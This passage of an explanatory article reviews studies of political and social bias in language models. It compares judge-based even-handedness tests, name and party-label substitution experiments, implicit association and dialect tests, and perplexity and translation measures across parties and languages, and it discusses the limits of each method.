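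Anthropic built the test, supplied the judge and makes two of the models tested. Its models did not rank first, and it published the prompts and grading instructions so others could repeat the work. But the conditions favoured Claude in two ways. Anthropic trains Claude to be even-handed in much the same sense that the test measures. It also ran Claude with its standing instructions to be balanced on politics, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without such instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that standing instructions can make an appreciable difference. Claude's scores therefore reflect what app users would experience more closely than GPT-5's do.

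OpenAI's evaluation, also from 2025, covers 100 topics with about 500 questions, written in five versions that run from liberal to conservative. Unlike the two sides of a paired request, these versions can ask about different things. On the Mexican border, the mildly liberal version asks why conservatives oppose immigrants, and the mildly conservative one asks about the costs of an open border. Good answers to these would differ in content, so comparing their length or evidence would be a poor measure of bias. Instead, a judge model, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer separately from 0 to 1 for the five kinds of biased behaviour that OpenAI defines, with higher scores meaning more bias.

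The worst bias scores for OpenAI's older models were 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, especially liberal rather than conservative ones. When biased, they usually stated opinions as their own, covered one side more fully, or amplified the user's emotive language. Even the example answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero, so a small score does not necessarily indicate bias.

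OpenAI also applied the method to real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all answers show signs of political bias. The rate among political answers could be much higher, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in a thousand were political, for example, 0.01% of all answers would equal a tenth of the political ones. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions.

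Results were less favourable in an outside test in 2026, when The Washington Post put political questions to six chatbots. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the most slanted answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases. Grok and Arya, a chatbot that the social network Gab markets to conservatives, leaned left more often than not. Hindi (2026), in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, likewise reports that ChatGPT presented left-leaning arguments most often.

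These results don't refute the developers' own, because the Post tested later models and measured something different. A model can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still give mostly left-wing arguments when a user asks an open question. Grok may be an example. It got a near-perfect score for even-handedness in Anthropic's test but leaned left in the Post's, though the two tests may have used different versions.

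### Descriptions of political figures

In all these audits, researchers decide which issues matter and what the two sides are. This works best where politics has two familiar camps, and less well in a comparison of countries such as China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, avoided the problem by asking models about people instead of issues. They chose 3,991 political figures born after 1850 who had Wikipedia pages in all six official languages of the United Nations: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish.

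The researchers first ask a model, without mentioning politics or ratings, to describe a person such as Edward Snowden. Then they open a new conversation, show the same model its description, and ask it to rate how favourable the description is on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". They ran this test on 19 models in November and December 2024, using only the languages that each model officially supports.

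A language model labeled each person with political themes based on their Wikipedia summary, and the ratings were then averaged for each theme to find patterns. The labels distinguish support from opposition, so a supporter of the European Union gets a different label from a critic. Because the scores are comparative, harsh descriptions of a dictator from every model aren't evidence of any model's lean, but a much kinder description from one model is.

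The differences between regions mostly matched the politics of the places where the developers work. Western models were relatively favourable to figures who stood for human rights, equality and minority groups. According to Dolan's summary of the results, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (2026), Chinese models favoured people associated with state stability and economic control, and were harsher towards Chinese dissidents. Models from Arab countries differed most from the rest.

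Buyl and colleagues also compared American models answering in English with Chinese models answering in Chinese. The people the American models rated much more favourably were mainly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Those the Chinese models preferred were mainly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

Models from the same country differed too. In English, Google's Gemini was the American model most favourable to progressive figures, while Grok was more favourable to figures associated with national sovereignty and central authority. Among Chinese models, Baidu's was more favourable to supporters of central planning, and Alibaba's to people who advocated for sustainability and disadvantaged groups.

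Ratings also varied with the prompt language. In English, French and Spanish, they were similar and relatively favourable to progressive figures. They were more favourable to supporters of the Chinese state in Chinese, to critics of the West in Russian, and to advocates of the free market in Arabic.

However, part of this language difference comes from the choice of models. Buyl and colleagues averaged over every model that supports a language, so the group of models differs between languages. Three of the nine models that answered in Russian come from Russia, but none of the eleven that answered in French do. The Russian average would therefore differ from the French one even if no model changed its ratings when the language changed. The six models that answered in all six languages allow a cleaner comparison. Dolan reports that switching from English to Chinese often changed a model's political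 lean.

The second stage also makes the results harder to interpret because each model rates its own text, so the score combines how it writes with how it rates text. Two models could write identical descriptions of Snowden and still get different scores if one rates "leaked classified documents" as criticism and the other rates it as a neutral fact. Buyl and colleagues intended this, since they count both the writing and the rating as expressions of the model's position. But users see only the descriptions, which may differ more or less than the scores suggest.

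### Can the judge be trusted?

In most of the other audits, a separate model judges the texts, so the same standard applies to every model under test. But the judge's own political lean can distort the results. In the voting-age example, a judge that leans towards votes at 16 might treat the remark about many experts disagreeing as a useful correction and rate the pair as even-handed.

The risk is smaller for simple judgements. Before using Llama 3.1 70B as their judge, Röttger and colleagues had people label 500 texts by stance. Measured against these labels, Llama had a macro F1 score of 0.77, where 1 is perfect and every category has equal weight. Most of its mistakes confused "only" in favour or against with "mostly", and it almost never confused a text in favour with a text against. Such errors would make the measured strength of a lean less accurate but rarely reverse its direction.

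In a comparison similar to its main test, Anthropic found that human graders agreed with each other 85% of the time on whether two answers were equally good, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs. The even-handedness scores that these two judges gave each model also correlated strongly (0.86). But they scored only six models, and one was far below the others, so this correlation is no evidence that the top four are in the right order.

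Some disagreements between judges have little to do with politics. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two judges differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on how strictly the judge grades evasive answers.

Agreement between judges also doesn't rule out a shared lean. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested three judges chosen for their different politics: Grok 4.1 on the right, GPT-4.1 mini on the left and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in between. On a scale where positive numbers mean left, the judges' scores averaged +50.1 for a left-wing text, −62.3 for a right-wing text and +15.5 for a balanced one. All three gave the balanced text nearly the same score.

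If that text was balanced, all three judges would rate a neutral model as moderately left-wing. Left-leaning judges might be expected to make the opposite error and rate left-wing texts as neutral. But the text may have leaned slightly left, and one example isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The judges easily distinguished the three texts, so they are more reliable for ranking models than for deciding whether a model is neutral.

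A judge might also favour its own writing. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which measures even-handedness in 16 languages, checks for this with 2,419 pairs of texts that three judges all graded. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge used for the main results, rated its own texts 0.45 percentage points less even-handed than the other two judges did, so it showed no sign of favouring itself. However, the judges' disagreements depended on the language and topic, so a judge could be fair on average and still skew the results for a particular language.

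Another check is to hide information that might prejudice the judge. *Poli-Bias* (2026), an audit of how models treat rival countries in international conflicts, compares scores before and after removing the countries' names from the prompts and answers. The scores barely changed. Such information is harder to hide in domestic politics, where an essay against abortion, for example, reveals its political side even if it names no party.

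Researchers could instead swap the quality of the two answers. In the voting-age example, they would write a second pair in which the essay against the change has full paragraphs and the essay in favour is a bare list. A fair judge should mark both pairs as uneven. If it does so only when the essay in favour is weaker, it is biased towards that side. Researchers could measure the bias by repeating the test over many topics and comparing how often the judge marks each kind of pair as uneven.

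Researchers can also measure bias without a judge model. One of the Manhattan Institute's measures compares the words models use with those used by Republican and Democratic members of Congress. This avoids relying on a judge model's judgment but ties the result to American party language, so the measure is hard to apply to texts in Swedish or Chinese.

Human readers are slower and more expensive than judge models, and they have political views too, but those views are known. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports on a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in models' answers on contentious topics. Because people judged the answers, a lean shared by judge models can't explain the result. The readers' own partisanship can't explain it either, since Democrats also saw the slant.

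## What does changing a single name or cue reveal?

In a substitution experiment, the researcher changes only one politically loaded element of a text, such as a name or a party label, and gives the model the same task for each version. This avoids much of the difficulty of comparing two essays, which differ in many ways and require someone to decide which differences matter.

Take an invented sentence in two versions:

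- After the vote, Emmanuel Macron said that nothing would change.
- After the vote, Marine Le Pen said that nothing would change.

The model has to label the sentence's sentiment towards the politician as positive, neutral or negative. The wording neither praises nor criticises anyone, so "neutral" is the right answer for both politicians. If the model answers "neutral" for Macron and "negative" for Le Pen, the name has changed its answer. Gender could explain one such difference, but the same shift across many sentences and many politicians from the same camp would be an implicit lean.

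The design comes from research on hiring discrimination, where researchers send employers identical applications under different names. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) applied it to language models in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, and their results show why it matters to change only one thing. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by about 1–3%. But the male and female versions also differed in descriptive words, such as "decisive" and "empathetic". When the researchers varied these words separately, the name, title and pronouns accounted for only a third to three fifths of the gap, and in some cases had no detectable effect.

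### 1,319 politicians in the same sentences

The largest political experiment of this kind is by Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*. They took 450 sentences from European news reports, a third of them positive about the person mentioned, a third neutral and a third negative. They kept only sentences that would still make sense with another politician's name, so they rejected one about an "IMF director". They then inserted the names of 1,319 politicians from many countries, ranging from the far left to the far right.

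This gave 593,550 prompts for each model and language, or nearly 25 million predictions across seven models and six languages (English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese). The models were GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-32B, and a small and a large version each of Llama 3 and Qwen. Newer models have since replaced all of them.

To measure how much the name matters, Elbouanani and colleagues calculate the entropy of the labels that each sentence receives, then average it over all *m* sentences:

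Inconsistency = (H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₘ) / m, where H = −Σ p log p

Here *p* is the share of names for which the model chose a given label. If a sentence gets the same label for every name, its entropy is 0. With base-2 logarithms, the entropy is 1 if half the names get "neutral" and half get "negative", and about 1.58 if the three labels are equally common. All 42 combinations of model and language were inconsistent to some degree.

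The researchers also compared average sentiment between political camps, because inconsistency doesn't show which politicians benefit. The models rated the same sentences more positively when they named left-wing, centre-left and centrist politicians, and more negatively when they named right-wing and far-right ones. There were exceptions, such as in Arabic, where GPT-4o-mini rated far-right politicians slightly higher than right-wing ones.

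The prompts may have contributed to the result for the far right. Each prompt included nine worked examples, and the only far-right politician in them was Marine Le Pen, in a sentence labelled "negative". This could have made the models more likely to choose that label for Le Pen, and perhaps for similar politicians. It can't easily explain why the models also rated the mainstream right lower.

The larger versions of Llama and Qwen had stronger biases than the smaller ones, and larger models were more consistent across languages. In Arabic, for example, the small Llama had no significant bias against the far right, but the large one did.

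The biases were stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. Models may treat politicians more evenly in the last three languages, or they may recognise the names less reliably. Most of the politicians were people Western media mention often, and a model can't react to someone's politics if it doesn't connect the name with them. Poorer recognition would also explain why smaller models looked less biased. Aya was an exception to the language pattern, with clear biases in Russian, Arabic and Chinese too. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest this is because its developer relied heavily on training data translated from languages such as English.

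The published significance tests for GPT-4o-mini give identical numbers for English and Chinese, probably because of a copying error, so they can't show whether the model behaves differently in the two languages.

Elbouanani and colleagues then replaced each politician with an invented person of the same gender, birth year and country. The differences between political camps largely disappeared, and the models became slightly more accurate in most cases. CEA-List's *Analyzing and reducing political bias in large language models*, a summary from the researchers' institute, reports that bias fell by about half overall.

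Some of the remaining variation was related to gender and nationality. Invented women scored 0.03 above the average and invented men 0.01 below it. Russian and other non-Western names tended to score lower, and three of the ten lowest-rated invented people were called Vladimir. Since about 90% of the far-right politicians in the sample were men, compared with 75% overall, gender probably explains a small part of the original gap.

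### The same motion from a different party

Party labels allow a similar test. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. They removed the introductions and arguments, leaving only the proposal, and told models to vote for or against it. Without a party label, the models voted most like left-wing and green parties. This lean is explicit because a vote is a stated position.

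The researchers then repeated the vote with one change, which was to describe the motion as coming from a particular party. They did this for every party in each parliament, whoever had really proposed the motion. Their Entity Bias Index is the resulting change in support:

Index = % of motions supported with the party's name − % supported without it

If a model supports 60% of motions without a label and 52% of the same motions when they supposedly come from Spain's far-right party Vox, the index for Vox is −8.

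Labels from conservative and far-right parties reduced support most consistently. These included Vox and the People's Party in Spain, the Conservatives and the Progress Party in Norway, and the VVD and Geert Wilders' PVV in the Netherlands. GPT-4o-mini was strongly biased against right-wing parties in all three countries. Increases in support for left-wing parties were smaller and varied more between models.

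Some models reacted to almost any party label. Mistral-7B became less supportive of motions from nearly every Norwegian party, and Llama 2 became more supportive of motions from every Spanish one. A uniform shift isn't a political lean, just as a habit of agreeing with every statement isn't. The index can also hide changes. If a party label switches 50 votes from "for" to "against" and another 50 from "against" to "for", the score is zero.

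Most of the models were small, and all are now old. The experiment also can't show whether language matters, because the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish prompts contained different motions and parties.

### Knowledge or bias?

A model might rate two politicians differently because of what they have done, and few people would call that political bias. In the sentiment experiment, for example, Adolf Hitler had one of the lowest scores (−0.81), and Giovanni Falcone, an Italian judge known for fighting organised crime, had one of the highest (+0.14).

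However, the models' task was to label the sentiment in a sentence, not to judge the person, so a neutral report that Hitler arrived in Munich should still be labeled neutral. Some of the scores are also hard to explain by the politicians' records. Nick Griffin, the former leader of the far-right British National Party, scored −0.36, slightly lower than Joseph Stalin at −0.34. The scores seem more likely to reflect the tone of the texts in which each name usually appears. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* describes similar patterns in ordinary language, where certain groups' names occur more often near negative words.

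The experiment with invented names doesn't show whether the model's responses to real names come from political bias or from knowledge of the politicians' records. An invented person has neither a political affiliation nor a record, so replacing the real names removes both effects. A better test would state a party for each invented politician, so that the model could react to their politics but not to anything they had done.

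Knowing which party wrote a text is more relevant when the text is ambiguous. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) asked four GPT and Llama models whether 200 statements from Austrian party manifestos were positive or negative about immigration. One of them was "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy." This probably means more open rules if it comes from the Greens and stricter ones if it comes from the far-right Freedom Party. A careful reader who knows Austrian politics could therefore reasonably interpret it differently depending on the party.

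The Green party label made the models 13.9 percentage points more likely to call a statement positive, and the Freedom Party label made them 17.2 points more likely to call it negative. In an earlier experiment with the same statements, people reacted to these two labels but not to those of the centrist parties. The models also reacted to the label of the centre-left Social Democrats. The labels had a larger effect on the models than on people. In the analysis closest to the original experiment, the Green label raised the chance of a "positive" answer by 46 points for the models and 22 for people.

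When a party label changes how a model reads a statement, the cause could be prior knowledge, bias or both. To separate them, researchers could compare ambiguous statements with clear ones. A party label can reasonably affect the reading of "a modern policy". If it also affects the reading of "we will admit fewer refugees", the model is giving the label more weight than the text.

Naming an author can change how far a model agrees with a statement. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements, each attributed to different authors. When the author was "a person from China", agreement fell in all four models, and most in the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner. On international politics, DeepSeek's agreement was 24 percentage points lower than when no author was given.

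In one case, DeepSeek scored a statement supporting Taiwanese independence at 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its reasoning was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, so it was rating whether the argument suited its supposed author rather than the argument itself. A lower score in this experiment doesn't necessarily mean a dislike of Chinese people, but it still penalises a Chinese author who disagrees with the government.

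The objection from knowledge is strongest for individual politicians and ambiguous texts. It is weaker for the parliamentary votes, where the proposal was identical whichever party it came from. A voter might still distrust a party's motives, but if the model's answers reflect that distrust, they depend on the party as well as the proposal.

### Tests adapted from psychology

Other experiments change a cue without asking for an assessment of anyone. The word association test by Bai and colleagues, which appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2025, gives a model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a mixed list of words about home and work. The model has to write one of the names after each word. The score is:

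Bias = share of Julia's words that are about home + share of Ben's words that are about work − 1

Suppose there are seven home words and seven work words. If Julia gets five home words and two work words, and Ben gets the rest, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A fully stereotypical split scores 1, and random answers average about 0.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, on 21 stereotypes and found bias on 19 of them. GPT-4 had done well on explicit tests. When a question didn't contain enough information to choose between two people, for example, it correctly said so 98% of the time. But in one association test, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black". In a related decision test, it tended to recommend white candidates for an executive job and Black candidates for a secretarial one.

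One explanation is that post-training teaches models to avoid openly prejudiced statements, and a word-sorting task doesn't look like a request for one. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) offers another for the results on race. In its experiments, post-training raised the share of biased associations from 64% to 91%, where 50% would mean no bias. The share fell to 38.5% when the prompts used names associated with racial groups instead of "black" and "white". The post-trained model apparently treated the two words as colours, so it didn't apply what it had learned about race.

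The score can also depend on whether the model reasons before it answers. Apsel and Jones repeated the test on 2025 models and found that reasoning reduced the average bias from 0.59 to 0.18 in Claude Opus 4.1 but made almost no difference in Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3.

Dialect can also be a cue. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models texts in African American English and in Standardized American English, some with the same meaning, and asked what the writer was like without mentioning race. The models, which ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated African American English with more negative traits than people had associated with African Americans in any study since 1933. They also matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs and sentenced them to death more often in hypothetical murder trials.

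When Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans directly, the models' answers were much more favourable than their reactions to the dialect. The gap was largest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models trained on human feedback. This training had improved what the models said about race but not how they reacted to the dialect. These models are now outdated, but the experiment shows that a model can do well on direct questions and still do badly on indirect cues.

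### From social to political associations

Both kinds of test have mainly measured social bias, meaning stereotypes about groups defined by things like race, gender or age. A model could have strong gender stereotypes and no preference between parties, so these results aren't evidence of a political lean.

A few of these tests concern politics. *Beyond Western Politics* (2025) counted how often models linked American parties with good and bad qualities, such as honesty and incompetence. Democrats received 600 positive associations and Republicans 48. The rate of positive associations was 93% for individual Democratic leaders and 6% for Republican ones.

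The objection from knowledge applies strongly to the comparison of leaders. The Democrats were Joe Biden, Barack Obama and John F. Kennedy, while the Republicans were Donald Trump, George Bush and Richard Nixon, who resigned over Watergate. A model that links Nixon with dishonesty is repeating a widely accepted judgement. The gap between the parties themselves is harder to explain this way, but making a model choose one party for each quality can turn a slight preference into a very lopsided count.

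A political version of the dialect test would need texts that suggest the writer's politics without stating them. This is difficult because typical cues, such as "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens", also express a view of the subject. Mentioning a writer's hobbies or home town would be subtler, but would also suggest their class, age or race.

### Explicit and implicit bias in English and French

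Explicit and implicit bias can also diverge between languages. In *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models*, Liang and Mahmoud (2025) tested GPT-4 for both in English, French, Spanish, Arabic and Chinese. The explicit test had 100 questions on each of five topics, all about people from different social groups. The implicit test was the one by Bai and colleagues. DeepL, a machine translation service, translated the questions and word lists.

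Liang and Mahmoud conclude that GPT-4 showed low explicit but high implicit bias in English, and little of either in French. If this is right, asking it only direct questions in English would have made it look less biased than it was. But these results again concern social bias, so they don't show that GPT-4 was more politically neutral in French.

French scored low only on some measures. It scored below 0.1 for implicit gender and religious bias, but above 0.4 for race and above 0.75 for age. On explicit gender questions where the text contained the answer, it scored 0.51, almost the same as English at 0.53.

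Even these explicit scores are hard to interpret. On nationality, GPT-4 answered more than 90% of such questions correctly in every language, yet its bias score was at least 0.5 in most languages, which means at least three quarters of its answers matched a stereotype. Since fewer than a tenth of the answers were wrong, the stereotypical answer must have been correct for most of the questions. A model could therefore get a high bias score just by answering correctly.

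Translation also complicates the implicit test. Psychologists developed many of its word lists for English speakers, and a French translation may lose the associations that made a word useful. "Dark", for example, can describe skin, a room or a mood, and French uses different words for some of these. A low French score could mean that GPT-4 had weaker stereotypes in French, or that the translated list was worse at detecting them. To find out which, researchers would need French lists that French speakers had tested.

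## What do a model's word probabilities show?

Questionnaires, writing requests and substitution experiments all give the model a task, but researchers can also measure how well it predicts something a politician has already said or written. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so researchers can calculate the probability of a whole text from the probabilities of its words. If one party's speeches are consistently less probable than another's, the model may have an implicit lean, or the speeches may be harder to predict for other reasons.

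### From word probabilities to perplexity

The probability of a text is the probability of its first word, times that of the second word given the first, and so on to the end. As Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, multiplying many probabilities soon gives a number too small for a computer to handle, so researchers add up logarithms instead. Here is an invented example with four words:

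| Word | Probability, given the words before it | Bits (−log₂ of the probability) |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | 1/64 | 6 |
| should | 1/4 | 2 |
| go | 1/8 | 3 |
| down | 1/2 | 1 |
| Whole text | 1/4,096 | 12 |

The total of 12 bits is the text's *negative log-likelihood* (NLL). It rises as a text becomes less probable, but also as it gets longer, so two other measures divide it by length:

NLL = −log₂ P(text) = 12 bits

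Perplexity = 2^(NLL / number of words) = 2^(12/4) = 8

Bits per character = NLL / number of characters = 12/20 = 0.6

A perplexity of 8 means that predicting each word was, on average, as hard as guessing among eight equally likely words. If the text had ended in "up", which had a probability of 1/8, the NLL would have been 14 bits and the perplexity about 11.3.

Real models predict *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Model families split text into tokens differently, so their perplexities aren't comparable. Bits per character avoids this problem but depends on spelling. The word for a coup is "puč" in Czech and "putsch" in German, so if each took 12 bits, the Czech word would score 4 bits per character and the German word 2. *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?* (2018) therefore proposed dividing by the number of characters in the text's English translation.

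These measures don't need a question, an answer or a judge model, so the result can't be affected by the wording of a prompt or by a model's tendency to agree with the user or refuse to answer. The method also works on base models. But it requires access to the model's probabilities, which chatbot apps don't show, and the researcher still has to choose the texts.

### Manifestos and speeches in 37 languages

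Lerner and Yvon (2026) applied these measures to party politics in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models: Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 4B and 8B, and Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The texts covered 37 languages and included party manifestos from 2018 onwards, national parliamentary debates from 2022 onwards, and European Parliament speeches from 2011.

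Longer texts tend to need fewer bits per character, because a model has more context later in a text. Some parties' texts were longer than others', which could have distorted the comparison. For the manifestos and national debates, Lerner and Yvon therefore selected texts so that all the parties in a language had a similar mix of lengths. They left out parties with fewer than 100 texts.

In most languages, bits per character differed significantly between parties (p < 0.01). Most of the exceptions were languages with little text, such as Icelandic, which had 63 manifesto texts per party. But the test shows only that some parties differ, and with thousands of texts even a small difference can be statistically significant.

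Lerner and Yvon looked at Portuguese more closely because both national collections had hundreds of texts for each of nine parties. For the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, speeches by the centre-left Socialist Party averaged 521 bits and those by the far-right party Chega 592, about 14% more. Speeches by Livre, a small green-left party, and the conservative CDS were even less probable, averaging 598 and 596 bits. The Communists had the second-lowest average, at 539.

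Lerner and Yvon conclude that the models predicted Chega and the radical-left Left Bloc worst. This conclusion fits the manifestos better than the speeches. Chega's manifesto texts had the highest NLL in all ten models, but the Left Bloc's speeches had a mid-range NLL of 574 bits in Llama 3.1 70B.

To compare countries, Lerner and Yvon sorted parties into five families and ranked the families' manifestos by bits per character within each of ten languages, which included English but not French. The family with the lowest figure got 4 points and the one with the highest got 0. If no family had an advantage, each would average 2.0.

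| Party family | Average score (range across ten models) |
|---|---|
| Social democratic | 3.0–3.3 |
| Conservative | 2.4–3.1 |
| Socialist and other left | 1.5–2.2 |
| Liberal | 1.5–2.0 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4–0.8 |

Nationalist parties came last in most languages, whichever model was used. But the ranking doesn't show how large the gaps are, because the party family in last place gets 0 points however small the margin. Lerner and Yvon's French-language paper on the same data, *Sur l’équité politique des grands modèles de langue multilingues*, describes the social democrats as only slightly better treated than the far right and nationalists.

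### Before and after post-training

Every sentence in the European Parliament collection exists in 21 languages and is labelled with its speaker's political group. Lerner and Yvon calculated each model's perplexity for the eight groups, counting unaffiliated members as one, and compared the base version with the instruction-tuned one. The two versions' perplexities were almost perfectly correlated (r = .99 for the Qwen and Llama models and .97 for Gemma). Lerner and Yvon infer that the differences between groups come from pretraining and that instruction tuning hardly affects them.

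The correlation shows that the pattern across groups stayed nearly the same, even where overall perplexity changed a lot. Gemma's perplexity for the centre-right European People's Party rose from 36.5 to 153.1 after post-training, but its perplexity for the other groups also rose, and the order of the groups barely changed.

This makes it unlikely that post-training created the pattern, but it doesn't show that pretraining did. If some groups' speeches are harder for any model to predict, perhaps because they contain more names and figures, both versions would show the same pattern. Studies of the training corpora could test the pretraining explanation more directly.

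The correlation also does not show that post-training leaves a model's political positions unchanged. A model could learn to decline political questions, or to argue for different policies, without changing which old speeches it predicts well.

### Which politicians are translated worse?

A model that gives a low probability to some politicians' speeches might also translate them badly. Lerner and Yvon (2025) had already studied translation in *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, published at the LREC conference in 2026. They used five instruction-tuned models to translate 23,386 sentences from the European Parliament in all 420 directions between 21 languages.

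Lerner and Yvon compared the results with the official translations using two automatic metrics. One, sBLEU, measures how many short word sequences the two texts share. The other, COMET, is a neural network trained to estimate translation quality. Because scores for different language pairs aren't comparable, they again ranked the groups. For each language pair, the best-translated group got 7 points and the worst got 0, so equal treatment would give each group an average of 3.5.

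The table shows the translation scores for Llama 3.1 70B, along with the perplexity of its base version from the later study:

| Political group | Perplexity | Translation rank score (sBLEU) | Translation rank score (COMET) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical left (GUE/NGL) | 19.7 | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Centre-left (S&D) | 17.7 | 5.08 | 5.47 |
| Greens and regionalists (Greens/EFA) | 21.0 | 3.81 | 1.06 |
| Liberals (ALDE) | 20.6 | 4.73 | 5.16 |
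| Centre-right (EPP) | 17.8 | 4.65 | 5.81 |
| Conservatives (ECR) | 21.6 | 3.33 | 4.32 |
| Eurosceptic right (EFD) | 17.9 | 3.33 | 3.44 |
| Members without a group | 21.7 | 2.00 | 2.40 |

According to sBLEU, all five models translated speeches by the radical left worst and those by members without a group, who included France's far-right National Front, second worst. COMET also gave the Greens low scores, while sBLEU put them close to 3.5. COMET is itself a trained model, so it may be less accurate for some groups' speeches than for others.

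The differences in quality were fairly small. When Llama 3.1 70B translated into French, its sBLEU score (on a scale from 0 to 100) averaged 31.6 for the centre-right and 28.8 for members without a group. When it translated into English, the groups' average scores ranged from 39.8 to 41.6. Readers might not notice such differences, and no human checked the translations.

Lerner and Yvon tested whether the speeches' topics could explain the gaps, using the parliamentary committee as a rough proxy. After accounting for committee, the political group still had a significant effect in at least 405 of the 420 language pairs when measured by COMET, and in 255 to 331 when measured by sBLEU. The original language of the speech didn't fully explain the gaps either. But a committee is a broad category, so two speeches about transport can still differ greatly in vocabulary.

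Groups with higher perplexity tended to get worse translations. Lerner and Yvon report rank correlations between −0.26 and −0.88, depending on the model and metric. With only eight groups, a correlation must be about −0.74 or stronger to be significant at the 5% level, and only the Qwen models reached this. The table also shows clear exceptions, such as Llama translating the liberals' speeches much better than the radical left's even though the liberals' had a higher perplexity.

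The correlations were stronger, from −0.52 to −0.95, when Lerner and Yvon measured the probability of the official translation given the original sentence. This is less surprising, because a model is unlikely to produce a translation to which it assigns a low probability. Perplexity measured on a speech alone is only a rough guide to how well a model will translate it.

### Does improbable mean disfavoured?

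Lerner and Yvon assume that a fair model would give equal perplexity to every party's texts. The mathematics of prediction gives a reason to doubt this standard. Averaged over many texts,

Bits the model needs = unpredictability of the texts + the model's error

Even a perfect model would need more bits to encode one party's texts than another's if the first party's texts were less predictable. Perplexity reflects only the sum of this unpredictability and the model's own error. Suppose one party's texts have 500 bits of unpredictability and 50 of model error, while another's have 450 and 100. Both totals are 550, so the model would look fair even though its error is twice as large for the second party.

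Style and vocabulary affect how predictable a text is. If two parties promise more money for hospitals and one lists every hospital by name, its manifesto will be harder to predict, although the policy is the same. The Portuguese Socialists governed in 2022 and 2023, and a governing party's speeches may be more formulaic than the opposition's. *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (2019) compared several Bible translations within German, French and English and found that some were harder to predict than others, despite having the same content. However, style accounted for less than half of the variation, and the models were much simpler than today's.

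A lack of training text can increase the model's error. Small parties probably write less and get less news coverage, so a model has fewer chances to learn how their members talk. This would be a real effect of pretraining, but it needn't involve politics, since the model would also be worse at predicting text from little-known organizations that aren't political. Size can't explain all of the differences, however, because Llama predicted speeches by the Eurosceptic EFD, one of the smallest groups in the European Parliament, almost as well as those by the two largest groups.

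Jurafsky and Martin warn that a model gives an artificially high probability to text that was in its training data. European Parliament proceedings are easy to find online, so a political group could look favoured because the training data contained more copies of its speeches. Lerner and Yvon found that only 0.2% of Qwen3 8B's translations exactly matched the official ones, so the model had probably not memorised many of the official translations, but it could still have seen the speeches.

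A model can also give a high probability to a view that it rejects when asked. An extremist slogan that many websites repeat is easy to predict. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) tested how closely probability and preference are related by having a judge model choose between answers in English and Chinese. The model's preferences had a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in perplexity, and it still favoured English when the perplexities were equal. The task wasn't political, but the result shows that perplexity can be a poor measure of what a model prefers.

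Researchers could control for style by comparing sentences that differ only in political direction, such as "Taxes should go down" and "Taxes should go up". Even then, a model might give "down" a higher probability because politicians promise tax cuts more often than tax rises.

Equal perplexity across politicians' speeches is easier to defend as a standard for how well a model serves them than as a test of its political preferences. High perplexity is a sign that the model may serve some politicians worse, for example by translating their speeches badly. Bad translation puts a member of parliament at a disadvantage whether the cause is ideology, rare words or missing data. Because any of these could be the cause, high perplexity can't show that the model is politically biased against them.

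### Mainstream parties, not simply the left

The models' word probabilities only partly match the left-wing lean found in questionnaires. Social democrats ranked first in the manifesto comparison, but conservatives came second, and in the European Parliament the centre-right was about as predictable as the centre-left. The Greens were less predictable than both, even though models often vote the same way as green parties when asked to vote on parliamentary motions. A model's answers can therefore match a party's policies even if the model is bad at predicting how the party's members talk.

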